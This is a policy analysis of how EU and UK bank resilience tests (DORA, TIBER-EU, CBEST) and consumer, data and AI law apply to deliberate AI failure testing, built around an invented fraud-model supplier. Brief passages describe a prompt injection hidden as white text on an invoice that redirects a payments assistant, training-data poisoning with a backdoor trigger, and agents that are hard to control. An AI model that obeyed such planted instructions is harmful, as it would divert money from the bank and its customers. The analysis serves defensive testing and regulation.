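UK regulators have the best figures, and dependence has grown with each survey. The latest is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) dates its publication to 26 October. Adoption was 75% in 2024, compared with the 86% Jakubowski reports.

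Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems firms listed, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the systems firms rated highly material, roughly those that matter most to them, the share rose from 35% to 53%. Only about 7% of all systems had that rating, though there were more of them than two years earlier.

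These figures don't show how many firms use the same supplier, since the 39% could be spread across a hundred small suppliers or come from one large one. The 2024 survey came closer to showing this. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms reported, according to *BoE/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS. For cloud computing, the figure was 73%, so firms shared AI model suppliers less than they shared cloud suppliers.

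Firms also know less about the models they buy. In the 2026 survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of outside AI systems, against 77% for their own, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. This is a decent argument for injecting failures, because a bank that can't see inside Kestrel's model will struggle to predict how it might go wrong but can still test how its own staff and systems respond to a failure.

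Supplier failures already affect banks regularly. In the first yearly report under DORA, regulators traced a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In October 2025, an outage that began in cloud infrastructure affected many financial firms (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

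### Bringing a supplier into one bank's test

One of Osterby's flags is the ability to alter the data that feeds the fraud model. If Kestrel runs the model, part of the route to that flag may lie on Kestrel's machines. Article 26 of DORA requires firms to identify the systems behind their critical functions, including those they have outsourced. If the test includes a supplier, the firm must make sure the supplier takes part, and the firm remains responsible for complying with DORA.

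Under Article 30, contracts for technology services that support critical functions must oblige the supplier to take part in the firm's threat-led tests and cooperate fully. But the firm has to get the supplier to agree to that clause. If a large AI company won't change its standard terms, Osterby must find another supplier or break the rules. The requirement also applies only if the model supports a critical function. A model that screens payments does, while one that drafts marketing emails probably doesn't.

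CBEST has no law like DORA behind it, so a British bank depends more on the terms it has negotiated. The bank's testers also need Kestrel's permission under the Computer Misuse Act.

The European Commission allows the supplier's staff to join the control team where the test's scope makes this relevant. Kestrel's head of security might join Osterby's control team and keep the test secret from her own analysts, who would be part of the blue team. She knows which machines also serve other customers, and she could stop her analysts from shutting down the model for all twelve banks in response to the "intruders".

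The Commission's bans protect suppliers only in part, because the ban on deliberately interrupting critical functions applies only to the tested firm's. It doesn't cover an online shop that uses Kestrel to screen its orders. The control team lead may suspend a test that threatens to disrupt the supplier, but doesn't have to.

### Pooled tests

Kestrel might object that testers inside its systems could slow the model down for the online shops, or see their data. Article 26(4) of DORA provides for this with the pooled test, a single test covering several financial firms that use the same supplier. At Kestrel it would go roughly as follows:

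1. **Agreement.** Osterby and Kestrel can use this route if Kestrel's part in an ordinary test would be likely to harm the quality or security of its service to customers outside DORA, or the confidentiality of their data. They agree in writing that Kestrel will hire outside testers itself.
2. **Finding the other banks.** Osterby's authority contacts the authorities responsible for the other banks, and together they assess whether a pooled test is feasible and suitable. The number of banks has to suit the complexity of the services.
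3. **Choosing a lead.** The authorities designate one bank to direct the test, after considering what Kestrel supplies to each bank and how to run the test efficiently. That bank's authority normally leads. The others can observe or assign their own test managers.
4. **Assessing the risks.** Each bank's control team assesses its own risks. The designated bank's team also assesses the risks of involving several banks at once, and the other teams help it.
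5. **Choosing scenarios.** At least one scenario must include the supplier's systems that support the banks' critical functions. The banks still need scenarios that target them directly.
6. **Finishing.** Each bank goes through all the steps of an ordinary test, from the first documents to the plan for fixes, unless the lead authority decides otherwise. The test then counts as each bank's own.

The Commission doesn't explain the rule on scenarios, but without it the banks could pool their tests and still not test Kestrel. Every scenario might start with a fake email to a bank employee and end on the bank's own servers.

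Pooling should appeal to Kestrel, because if each of its twelve banks included it in a separate test every three years, it would face one every three months on average. Hiring the testers also lets Kestrel write the confidentiality terms that protect the shops. But the testers then work for the company they are attacking, which is presumably why a bank has to direct them.

A pooled test would be harder to keep secret. If about a dozen people at each bank know of the test, some 144 people across the banks could reveal it, plus those at Kestrel. The banks would also need to find dates that suit all of them, and some freeze changes at different times of year.

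An authority worried about Kestrel can't order a pooled test on its own, because the Commission's procedure starts with a firm that intends to run one, and Kestrel has to agree. Joint tests are easier to arrange. They cover firms in the same group that share systems, or that use the same technology supplier belonging to the group, and authorities must prefer them to separate tests if they save money without weakening the result. But an AI developer outside the group can be included only in an ordinary or a pooled test.

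It is unclear whether anyone has run a pooled test yet. Firms don't usually announce their tests, and the first three-year cycle under DORA is still in progress.

### What authorities can demand of suppliers directly

An authority might prefer to deal directly with Kestrel instead of going through twelve contracts. Both the EU and the UK now have powers over suppliers they class as critical.

In the EU, the three financial supervisory authorities choose which suppliers to oversee. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including parts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect the supplier and fine it for refusing to cooperate with an inspection. It can also recommend changes, but these recommendations aren't binding. If a supplier ignores them, national authorities can, as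 a last resort, tell banks to stop using the service. If twelve banks rely on the same model, that remedy could cause the disruption the authorities wanted to prevent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over American suppliers.

In the UK, HM Treasury designates some suppliers as "critical third parties", which the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) explains that these suppliers must follow operational resilience rules that the regulators set and enforce. Among other things, they must test whether they could keep their important services running through severe but plausible disruption. Regulators could ask an AI supplier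 to include a scenario in which a model keeps running but gives wrong answers.

The UK regime took some time to start. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and for the regulators to run AI stress tests. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, dated 1 April 2026, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied that the Treasury had not yet designated anyone. She added that an AI provider could be designated if its failure would threaten financial stability.

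The Treasury designated parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties from 13 July. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) reports that, after the July round, the committee said the government might need to consider particular AI firms.

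The EU is in a similar position. Officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct oversight through DORA, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to AI models, so the regimes may already reach some AI suppliers. But UK oversight applies only to specific services that matter to the whole financial system, so Google Cloud's designation doesn't by itself bring Google's models under supervision. The cloud could also run normally while a model running on it scores every payment wrongly.

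Designation would help most by putting duties on the AI supplier itself. The 2026 survey suggests firms would welcome this, since 54% of respondents had difficulty applying their model management rules to models they buy. But the Treasury can designate a supplier only if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, and Kestrel's twelve banks might not be large enough for that.

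### What Kestrel could safely degrade for one bank

A supplier with many customers usually identifies each one by a digital key that the customer sends with every request. Kestrel can therefore treat Osterby's requests differently from other customers' requests. Software companies already do something similar when they test a new version on a few customers before releasing it to everyone.

| Fault | How Kestrel would cause it | Effect on other customers |
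|---|---|---|
| No answer, or a slow one | Refuse or delay requests that carry Osterby's key | None, if the rule is correct |
| Worse answers | Send Osterby's requests to a separate, weaker copy of the model | None, if the copy has its own machines |
| Altered answers | Change the scores on their way back to Osterby | None, if the program handles only Osterby's requests |
| A fault in the shared model | Change the model that everyone uses | All of them get the fault |
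| Overload | Flood the shared machines with requests | The model may slow down or stop for all of them |

Kestrel could offer the first three, but not the last two. Even the first three depend on a rule that someone could get wrong, for example by entering another bank's key. Kestrel should try the rule on a dummy customer first and set it to expire automatically. Osterby should also be able to switch the fault off without phoning Kestrel, so that it can stop the test at any hour.

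Osterby could cause many of these faults without Kestrel's help. It could blank the merchant's country before sending a payment to be scored, or change the score after it arrives. This is safer for the other banks because Kestrel's systems don't change. Osterby needs Kestrel mainly to learn how Kestrel responds, such as how long its support staff take to find the fault, whether they warn other customers, and whether they can restore the previous version.

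Even if Kestrel directs the fault only at Osterby, the effects could still spread. If Kestrel retrains the model every week on the payments that its banks approved or reported as fraud, Osterby's mistakes could end up in the model that every bank uses. Kestrel would have to leave out Osterby's data from the test. Money stolen in the frauds that Osterby misses is harder to contain, because it may go to accounts at other banks, which then have to help trace it.

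A fault at one bank also can't show what happens when all twelve have it. The banks could run a joint exercise with made-up payments. Kestrel would give bad scores only to those payments, while staff at all twelve banks worked as normal. No customer would lose money, and Kestrel would find out whether it could handle twelve worried banks at once. But the exercise wouldn't produce customer complaints, which are how the bank in the earlier example learned that its model was failing.

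## Which AI failures do present official tests cover?

A pooled test can take testers inside Kestrel's systems, but only to imitate an attack. Nobody attacked Kestrel when its update misread the merchant's country, so whether an official test would cover an AI failure depends largely on its cause. Four cases cover most of what could go wrong at Osterby:

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| An attacker uses AI | A gang has an AI agent search the bank's old servers for flaws and clones an engineer's voice to fool the helpdesk |
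| An attacker subverts the bank's own AI | A thief blanks the merchant's country in the data that feeds the fraud model, so that his stolen cards get through |
| The AI stops | Kestrel's model gives no answer for five hours on a Friday |
| The AI keeps running but is wrong, and nobody attacked it | Kestrel releases its faulty update |

The thief and the faulty update would leave Osterby's analysts with the same bad scores and angry customers, but the rules for threat-led tests treat the two causes very differently.

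### When an attacker uses AI

Threat-led tests need almost no change to cover this case. It still involves an attacker with a motive, and the rules don't limit which attackers' tools the testers can copy. The European Commission also requires the intelligence report to consider technological trends in finance. If Osterby's provider finds that a gang is cloning voices, the testers can clone voices too, within the ethical limits in their plan.

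This is also the case that seems to worry the authorities most. In May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury warned that the best AI models could already outdo a skilled human attacker, faster and more cheaply. According to a summary of the Bank's July report on financial stability by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, the AI Security Institute had found that the newest models could carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help, but its tests hadn't yet shown that they could reliably break into well-defended targets. The Bank is now updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can do, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

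The timetable may be a bigger problem than the rules. In June 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together UK authorities and financial firms, said firms might have to fix flaws in days instead of weeks (A&O Shearman, *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience*, 2026). Osterby's plan for fixes is due 20 weeks after the attack ends. The control team can start fixing a critical weakness sooner, but a bank that waited for the plan would leave its other weaknesses open for months.

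### When an attacker subverts the bank's own AI

Suppose Osterby's payments staff use an AI assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares the payments. A thief could hide white text on an invoice telling the assistant to use a different account number. Testers can try the same thing, aiming to divert one euro of the bank's money. Under the rules, this is an ordinary integrity scenario, although the method of entry is unusual.

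Poisoning is harder to test. An attacker poisons a model by changing its training data so that it learns something false. If testers did this to the fraud model and the bank retrained it overnight, the new model would misjudge real payments the next day. The bank could go back to an older version, but it couldn't easily correct what the new one had learned. Poisoning the live model therefore looks like the "uncontrolled modification" that the Commission forbids, so testers would probably have to stop after showing that they could edit the training data, or poison a copy of the model instead.

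France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has rehearsed an attack on an AI model without touching live systems. Its *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes the scenario for a crisis exercise at the AI Action Summit that February. Attackers break into a network, poison a model's training data and later trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour they planted in the model. The main victim is an invented airport, so the exercise could let the attack succeed completely without disrupting a real one.

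A threat-led test can therefore cover this case, but nothing guarantees that it will. The Commission requires a bank to set at least a provisional flag for each system it lists as supporting a function in scope. But a bank could list the payment platform as one system and never mention the model inside it. The Commission's list of required skills for outside testers includes social engineering, physical break-ins and writing code to exploit flaws, but doesn't mention AI. So an authority could approve a red team that has never attacked a model.

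### When the AI stops

If an attacker might stop the model, testers can look for a way to shut it down. They can't shut it down themselves, because of the ban on compromising continuity, so Osterby wouldn't learn how its payments would run without the model.

If a power cut stops Kestrel's model, there is no attacker to imitate, so other exercises cover this failure better. DORA separately requires firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch to backup systems. Firms run those tests themselves, without a test manager from the authority. In October 2026, according to Business Quarter, CMORG ran an industry-wide simulation of a disruption at a global cloud provider.

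A cloud failure could take down many AI models at once, so the exercise comes close to simulating an AI outage. But a model can also stop while the cloud service it runs on is working normally. The ESRB (2026), which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, lists dependence on a few AI providers as a concern alongside dependence on cloud providers.

Banks seem more confident that they could withstand AI disruption than their testing justifies. KPMG (2026) reported in July that more than nine in ten banking executives said they could withstand a large-scale AI disruption. About half had run only one scenario test for it, and more than a quarter had run none. KPMG sells related advice, and the executives may have had different kinds of disruption in mind, but many of them can't have had much evidence for their answer.

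### When the AI is wrong and nobody attacked it

A threat-led test has no obvious place for Kestrel's faulty update. For each scenario, the testers' plan must describe a simulated attacker's intent, motives and goals, and specify when the testers will break in, move through the systems and get out. A software update has no motive, and no break-in is needed because Kestrel is supposed to install it.

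The test would also focus on staff who are less likely to notice bad scores. The Commission's examples of the blue team's work are security monitoring, running the infrastructure, the helpdesk and handling incidents. The fraud analysts and whoever looks after the model are the most likely to notice bad scores, but they might never see the testers' report or take part in the replay.

The only way in might be scenario-X, the one scenario in a test that need not come from current threat intelligence.

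### Does an accident count as scenario-X?

Under Article 10(4) of the Commission's rules, no more than one scenario may be "non-threat-led". That scenario may rest on a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat" that is useful given how threats to the firm are likely to develop.

The article's wording supports including accidents. It says that the scenario may be non-threat-led and, separately, that it may be based on an imagined threat, but it doesn't require such a threat. The ECB seems to agree in its TIBER-EU handbook, which first discusses scenarios built on attack methods that nobody has seen yet, and then adds that a scenario might be very relevant to a firm "even though it is not threat-led". That addition would be redundant if it meant only new kinds of attack. The word "threat" doesn't necessarily exclude accidents either, because DORA takes its definition of a cyber threat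 from the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which covers any event that could disrupt a system and doesn't mention intent.

The case against starts with the term "threat-led", which the people who run these tests use to mean that the scenario comes from intelligence about real attackers. A scenario without that intelligence could still be an attack, just one that nobody has used yet, such as a swarm of AI agents that breaks into a hundred banks in one night. The ECB's definition supports this reading, since it describes scenario-X as a way to investigate "future or otherwise relevant attack vectors", meaning ways in for an attacker. Every scenario, including scenario-X, must also describe a simulated attacker.

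The Commission's detailed rules allow a "potentially fictive" threat, which isn't a real attacker. Someone could object that DORA defines these tests as imitating real attackers, and that the Commission's rules can't override the Act. But that objection would rule out fictive threats too.

The narrower reading is probably right, mainly because the test must simulate an attacker. The difference may not matter much in practice, though, because an attacker is easy to invent. Osterby could propose a scenario in which a resentful engineer at Kestrel deliberately releases an update that misreads the merchant's country. That would be a fictive threat under either reading, and Osterby would see the same bad scores as if the engineer had made a mistake.

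When a bank invents an attacker for a test, it can overlook failures that the attacker would not want to cause. For example, a thief who wants stolen cards to get through has no reason to make the model refuse every honest customer who has recently moved house, but a careless update might do that.

The threat intelligence provider would also have to write the scenario. Its expertise is in criminals and spies, so Osterby would need to add people who know how models fail. Osterby might have to run a fourth scenario too. The ECB counts scenario-X as one of the three scenarios a test needs, but the Commission's list of what goes in the intelligence report seems to require three scenarios with profiled attackers and mentions scenario-X separately.

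### What the ban leaves of scenario-X

Even if the ECB approves the scenario with the resentful engineer, Osterby can't have the testers blank the merchant's country for real payments. The ban on compromising continuity may cover only outages, but the ECB also tells testers to keep risks such as "degradation of service" to an absolute minimum, and blanking the country would clearly degrade the fraud model.

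The testers could stop after showing that they could have released the faulty update. They could also make fifty payments between the bank's own accounts look like fraud and blank the field for those payments. This would show whether a second check catches what the model wrongly lets through, but not whether anyone notices that the model has got worse, because nobody would spot fifty unusual payments among a million.

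Adding more made-up payments doesn't solve this. In the earlier example, the bank blocks 2,800 payments a day, and one in four is fraudulent. To lower that share to one in ten without affecting a real customer, the bank would have to add 4,200 made-up payments to the blocked list, and staff would immediately notice that it had grown to 7,000 entries.

So under either reading, scenario-X could test the route to the model and some of the checks behind it. It couldn't measure how long staff take to notice bad scores, and that measurement is the main reason for wanting the test.

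### Exercises that leave live systems alone

The ban doesn't matter for exercises in which the failure happens only on paper. UK and EU authorities have planned or backed several such exercises since 2025 and have asked banks for plans, but most of this work is about attacks that use AI rather than failures of AI. International work leans the same way. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) covers cyber threats from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and how financial authorities are responding.

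CMORG keeps a Dynamic Scenario Library, which UK Finance calls the industry's guide to the severe but plausible scenarios that firms are testing. The October 2025 version includes two AI scenarios. Breeden says both are based on attackers using new AI technologies. A bank that works through them will therefore probably not consider accidental failures of its own models.

The ECB's main demand on AI in 2026 also concerned attackers. It gave the banks it supervises directly until 31 October to submit an action plan on the cyber risks of frontier AI, according to Capco's *The ECB and ESRB’s wake-up call*. To make room, it postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September to the following February. A bank like Osterby would have to cover better monitoring, outdated technology, its suppliers and recovery from incidents. The consultancy KPMG offers to rescore banks' controls against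 AI attack scenarios. Some of this would also help with Kestrel's update, especially the work on recovery and suppliers. But the ECB asked for a written plan, which doesn't show whether a bank's recovery would work in practice.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms would be ready for "AI-driven market shocks". AI could cause such shocks without anyone using it in an attack.

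Breeden replied for the Bank on 1 April, agreeing that stress tests were valuable but rejecting the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She wrote that the Bank was working AI scenarios into "various forms of cyber and operational testing", but didn't say whether the AI in them would attack or fail. She also described work with foreign authorities to simulate AI trading agents and learn when they might herd (all buy or sell at once).

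Herding doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cases. The harm could come from the agents' similarity even if each did exactly what its owner wanted, so a bank that tested only its own agent would find nothing wrong. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Bank of England repeated the concern in November. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that officials had discussed AI turmoil as a subject for the next exercise covering the whole financial system, but had decided nothing as of October.

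The Bank of England's plan to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) is the hardest to classify. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the test as a voluntary exercise to which the Bank invites the most important firms in turn. In the 2024 round, firms modelled the effects of an imagined disruption, sent in data and discussed their responses at workshops.

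Business Quarter's account of the 2027 scenario mostly describes sophisticated cyber incidents, in which attackers would use AI. It also mentions "AI-related operational disruption", which could include a model that fails by itself. The Bank of England is at least aware of that possibility, since its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents. The scenario will probably centre on an attack, but the Bank could still add an accidental failure. A separate exercise in December, in which the authorities practise coordinating their response to several AI-related cyber incidents at once, seems to be about attacks.

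The Bank's 2022 stress test is a good model for a scenario in which an AI system gives wrong answers. In it, providers and users of a UK retail payments scheme worked through a disruption that damaged the integrity of data. One lesson was that firms should plan how to limit the harm to customers, for example by giving them credit, as well as how to make the payment another way. The test would need few changes to cover wrong fraud scores.

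The weakness of a paper exercise, though, is that firms estimate their own responses. If Osterby believes its analysts would notice bad scores within two days, it will put two days into its model, and the exercise won't reveal that the true figure is nine.

### The case that no live test reaches

Official live tests can cover the two cases that involve an attacker, at least up to the point of harm. None currently covers an AI that gives wrong answers without an attacker. Firms can rehearse an accidental outage in their own yearly continuity tests, but no authority supervises a live test of one.

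The authorities have reasons to put attackers first. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, according to Business Quarter. Authorities could also adapt existing frameworks, CBEST and TIBER-EU, to new attackers without asking firms to accept a new kind of risk.

Accidental AI errors have their own rules but no live test. Breeden points to the model risk principles that the Bank issued for banks in 2023, and to meetings where supervisors and banks' chief risk officers discussed independent validation and continuous monitoring of AI models. Validation checks the model, and monitoring should catch changes in how it behaves. A bank could do both on paper and still have nobody reading the monitoring reports outside working hours.

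The FCA also runs a scheme called AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI services in real markets with the regulator's support. The scheme aims to help firms introduce AI safely. Nobody deliberately makes the AI fail, so the FCA would see a failure during these tests only if one happened by chance.

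## May customers be exposed to a deliberate AI failure?

Osterby's testers can legally break into a payment server because the bank has given them permission. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act and similar laws in EU countries, the legality of a break-in depends on whether someone entitled to control the computer authorised it. This is why the Bank of England reminds CBEST testers to get permission. Even when the ECB orders a test, Osterby signs the contract that authorises the testers.

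The bank's permission is enough because the systems belong to the bank, or to a supplier that has also agreed, and because a test that goes to plan does not harm customers.

Osterby could also blank the merchant's country in its own payment data without breaking any hacking law. But the test would affect people who never agreed to it. One customer's card might stop working at a pharmacy, and another might lose €400 to a fraud that the model would normally have caught. If the bank ran a similar test on its loan model, it might refuse a loan to someone who should have had one. Osterby can't consent for these people, so whether it may run the test depends on the laws that protect them.

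### The Consumer Duty

If Osterby were British, the main obstacle would be the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that has applied since July 2023 to products on sale and since July 2024 to those no longer sold. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and in particular must avoid causing them foreseeable harm. A deliberate AI failure seems to break the rule on foreseeable harm almost by definition, because the bank causes the harm and has probably estimated it beforehand.

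The Duty can't forbid all foreseeable harm, since the bank knows that the fraud model in the earlier example blocks 2,100 honest payments on a normal day. Those customers put up with some inconvenience in return for protection from fraud. The bank could argue that a test protects them too, by shortening the next real failure. I expect a supervisor to find this argument weaker than the one for everyday blocking, because the 600 extra customers whose payments the model blocks on the day of the test get worse protection that day and may never benefit.

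The FCA has said it would rather rely on its existing rules than write new ones for AI. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice and which LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes as help with applying those rules. Prickett's *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (2026) says the regulator urges firms to focus on consumer outcomes and resilience. A deliberate AI failure in a live service would set these two aims against each other, since some customers would get a bad outcome so that the service became more resilient.

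Whoever signed off such a test would also take a personal risk. Under the UK's senior managers regime, named executives answer for problems in their area if they haven't taken "reasonable steps" to prevent them. A few respondents quoted in the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) argued that uncertainty about that phrase already makes managers reluctant to use AI. Managers would be even more reluctant to approve a deliberate AI failure.

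### Decisions that a computer makes alone

Data-protection law adds rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Blocking a single card payment probably doesn't qualify, but freezing a card for a week when rent is due might.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans such decisions unless, for example, the customer explicitly consents. The UK had the same rule until 5 February 2026, when new Articles 22A to 22D replaced it with a more permissive system based on safeguards (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). UK customers must be able to learn about the decision, comment on it, ask for a person to step in, and contest it. The rules are stricter where the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records (Slaughter and May, *New ICO guidance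 on ADM*).

Neither version mentions deliberate failures, but both would make a secret one awkward. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of an automated decision's logic and result (Chambers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*). Suppose an applicant asks Osterby why it refused her loan. The genuine explanation is that Osterby deleted her income from the model's data to see whether its staff would notice. It can't tell her that during the test without risking the secret, and any other answer would be false. It could perhaps wait, because the GDPR normally allows a month to reply and the test might be over by then.

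EU and UK law also require firms to keep personal data accurate and use it fairly. Deleting an applicant's income is hard to reconcile with these duties. Changing her score instead wouldn't help much, because the score is also personal data.

### The EU's rules for trying out new AI

The EU's AI Act does contain rules for testing AI on real people. They cover "high-risk" systems, meaning those in uses that the Act lists as especially sensitive. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* and the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set the conditions, which include these:

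- The company submits a plan to the national authority (for a bank, normally its financial supervisor), which has to approve it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can go ahead, unless national law rules out silent approval.
- The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and six months at most. The company can extend it by up to six more.
- Participants give informed consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
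- The company protects participants who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability.
- Someone can effectively reverse or disregard whatever the AI decides.
- The company reports serious incidents and either limits the harm at once or suspends the test. It is liable for any damage.

To get consent under Article 61 of the EU AI Act, a company has to tell people the aims of the test, how long it will last, what inconvenience it might cause and how to get a decision reversed. People must be free to refuse without losing anything, and they must get a dated copy of their consent. A line in the account's terms and conditions wouldn't meet these requirements, because a customer couldn't refuse it and keep the account.

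These testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 but did not change the date of the testing rules. It also extended the testing rules to AI in some regulated products.

The AI Act's rules on real-world testing do not fit Osterby's case. According to Recital 141, in the Act's preamble, the testing regime is meant to speed up the development and launch of new systems. Article 60 covers only tests done before a system goes on the market or into service, and the Act defines real-world testing as using a system for its intended purpose to check that it meets the requirements. Osterby's loan model is already in service. Its fraud model is even further outside the rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit assessment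 but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

So Osterby can't get approval under Article 60 to make a working model fail. Someone who volunteers to try a new loan model under that article has a right to refuse, a right to withdraw and a way to reverse the result, but the Act's testing rules give none of these protections to the customers Osterby would expose to a deliberate failure.

Other parts of the Act might still stop the bank. From December 2027, a firm that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the supplier's instructions and make sure any data it feeds in is relevant to the system's purpose. Deleting applicants' incomes would probably break both rules. However, a model in service before that date will be exempt from most of the Act unless its design changes significantly.

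A bank could avoid the problem by causing the failure before launch. Osterby's test plan for a new loan model might have it lose the income data of consenting applicants for two days in the third month. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and open to human oversight, so testing whether staff catch the failure would plausibly count as checking those requirements. But staff watch a new model closely, so the test may not show whether they would catch the failure in the third year, which is what the bank wants to know.

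Asking customers for the same kind of consent for a model already in service needn't warn the staff, though it might warn criminals. The bigger problem is that too few customers might agree. Suppose those who agree make 5% of the payments, and the bank corrupts only their scores. The fraud model would still block 2,800 payments a day, and the number of fraudulent ones among them would fall from 700 to 670, or from 25% to just under 24%. No analyst would notice that, so the test would measure nothing.

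The Act allows testing without consent only for law enforcement. If asking people would make the test impossible, the police can go ahead without asking, but only if neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on those people, and the police must delete the personal data afterwards. The exception doesn't apply to banks, but it seems right that they too shouldn't harm people they can't ask. A secret failure in a live fraud model would usually harm customers who hadn't consented.

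### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The UK has no equivalent of Article 60. The closest scheme is the FCA's AI Live Testing, in which firms try out new AI in real markets. Taking part is voluntary and firms compete for places, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025). The FCA asks for firms with a mature prototype that they expect to launch soon, according to its *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026).

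Seven firms joined the first group in October 2025, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) chose eight for the second, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, and they began testing in April 2026. Scottish Widows is in both groups. The second group's projects include AI agents that make payments, credit-score insights for consumers and money-laundering detection, so some deal with customers directly and others do not.

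The main safeguard is help from FCA staff and Advai, a London firm that specialises in testing AI. They work with each participant on how to manage the risks and monitor the system once it is live. In its announcement of the second group, the FCA doesn't mention customers' consent, compensation or a limit on how many people a test can affect. Firms must still follow the ordinary rules. In its reply to MPs, summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA pointed to the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime as the basis for its testing services.

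There are few results so far. The FCA's October examples of good and poor practice draw partly on the scheme, but testing runs until the end of 2026 and the evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027. It would help if that report gave the number of customers involved and how many complained or lost money, because the announcements don't give enough information to judge whether the FCA's presence protects people as well as the EU's written conditions would.

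AI Live Testing shows that a regulator will support a firm while imperfect AI deals with real people, but only when the firm hopes the AI will work. Some respondents to the FCA's proposal wanted to go further. They suggested that firms include AI failure testing in their business continuity assessments, and a significant number wanted rigorous stress tests with unexpected or hostile inputs. The FCA reported these views but didn't adopt them. They are also weak evidence of what banks want, since 52 of the 67 responses came from organisations that the FCA doesn't regulate.

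Respondents also liked the idea of "regulatory comfort", such as individual guidance for a firm trying something new. A bank that planned to cause a failure would need stronger comfort. It would want the FCA to agree beforehand that the expected harm wouldn't breach the Consumer Duty, and it isn't obvious that the FCA should agree to that.

### A small harm now or a larger one later

The argument in favour is that a test can help the bank notice later failures sooner. In the earlier example, each day of bad scores means 600 more missed frauds. If the bank's staff would take nine days to notice a real failure, 5,400 frauds would be missed. If a test exposed this weakness and the bank then cut the delay to two days, the next failure would lead to 1,200 missed frauds, which is 4,200 fewer.

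A test that the bank stopped after one day would cause it to miss up to 600 frauds. On these figures, the test is worth running if there is more than a one in seven chance that the model really fails while the improvement lasts. Given how often suppliers change things, that seems quite likely.

But a test that ran until somebody noticed would make the bank miss 5,400 frauds, more than the test could prevent in a single real failure. So the argument supports only short tests, which can't measure the full delay. If nobody had noticed after one day, the bank wouldn't know whether noticing would have taken two days or ninety, but knowing that it took more than one would probably be enough to make the bank act.

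The calculation also overstates the test's benefit by comparing it with doing nothing. The bank might get much of the 4,200 without a live failure, by asking whether anyone checks a sample of blocked payments. Only the benefit a live failure adds beyond that can justify the harm.

Another objection is that the customers harmed by the test are not the ones who benefit, and better numbers wouldn't resolve this. A customer whose card fails at the pharmacy today gains nothing from another customer's card working in three years. The bank has used him, without asking, to learn about its own staff.

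Defenders of testing can reply that customers don't agree to real failures either. A bank that never rehearses also puts its customers at risk, and for longer. Banks already expose people to risk whenever they update their software, often starting with a small group, and they don't ask that group for consent.

I find the first half of this reply fairly convincing, and the second half less so. A bank expects an update to work for the customers who get it first, whereas it expects a fault injection to make their service worse. A closer parallel is the medical trial in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. Ethics committees sometimes approve these trials, but the volunteers know they will be infected, the disease is treatable, and doctors monitor them throughout. Hardly anyone would defend such a trial if the participants didn't know about the infection,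 however useful the vaccine.

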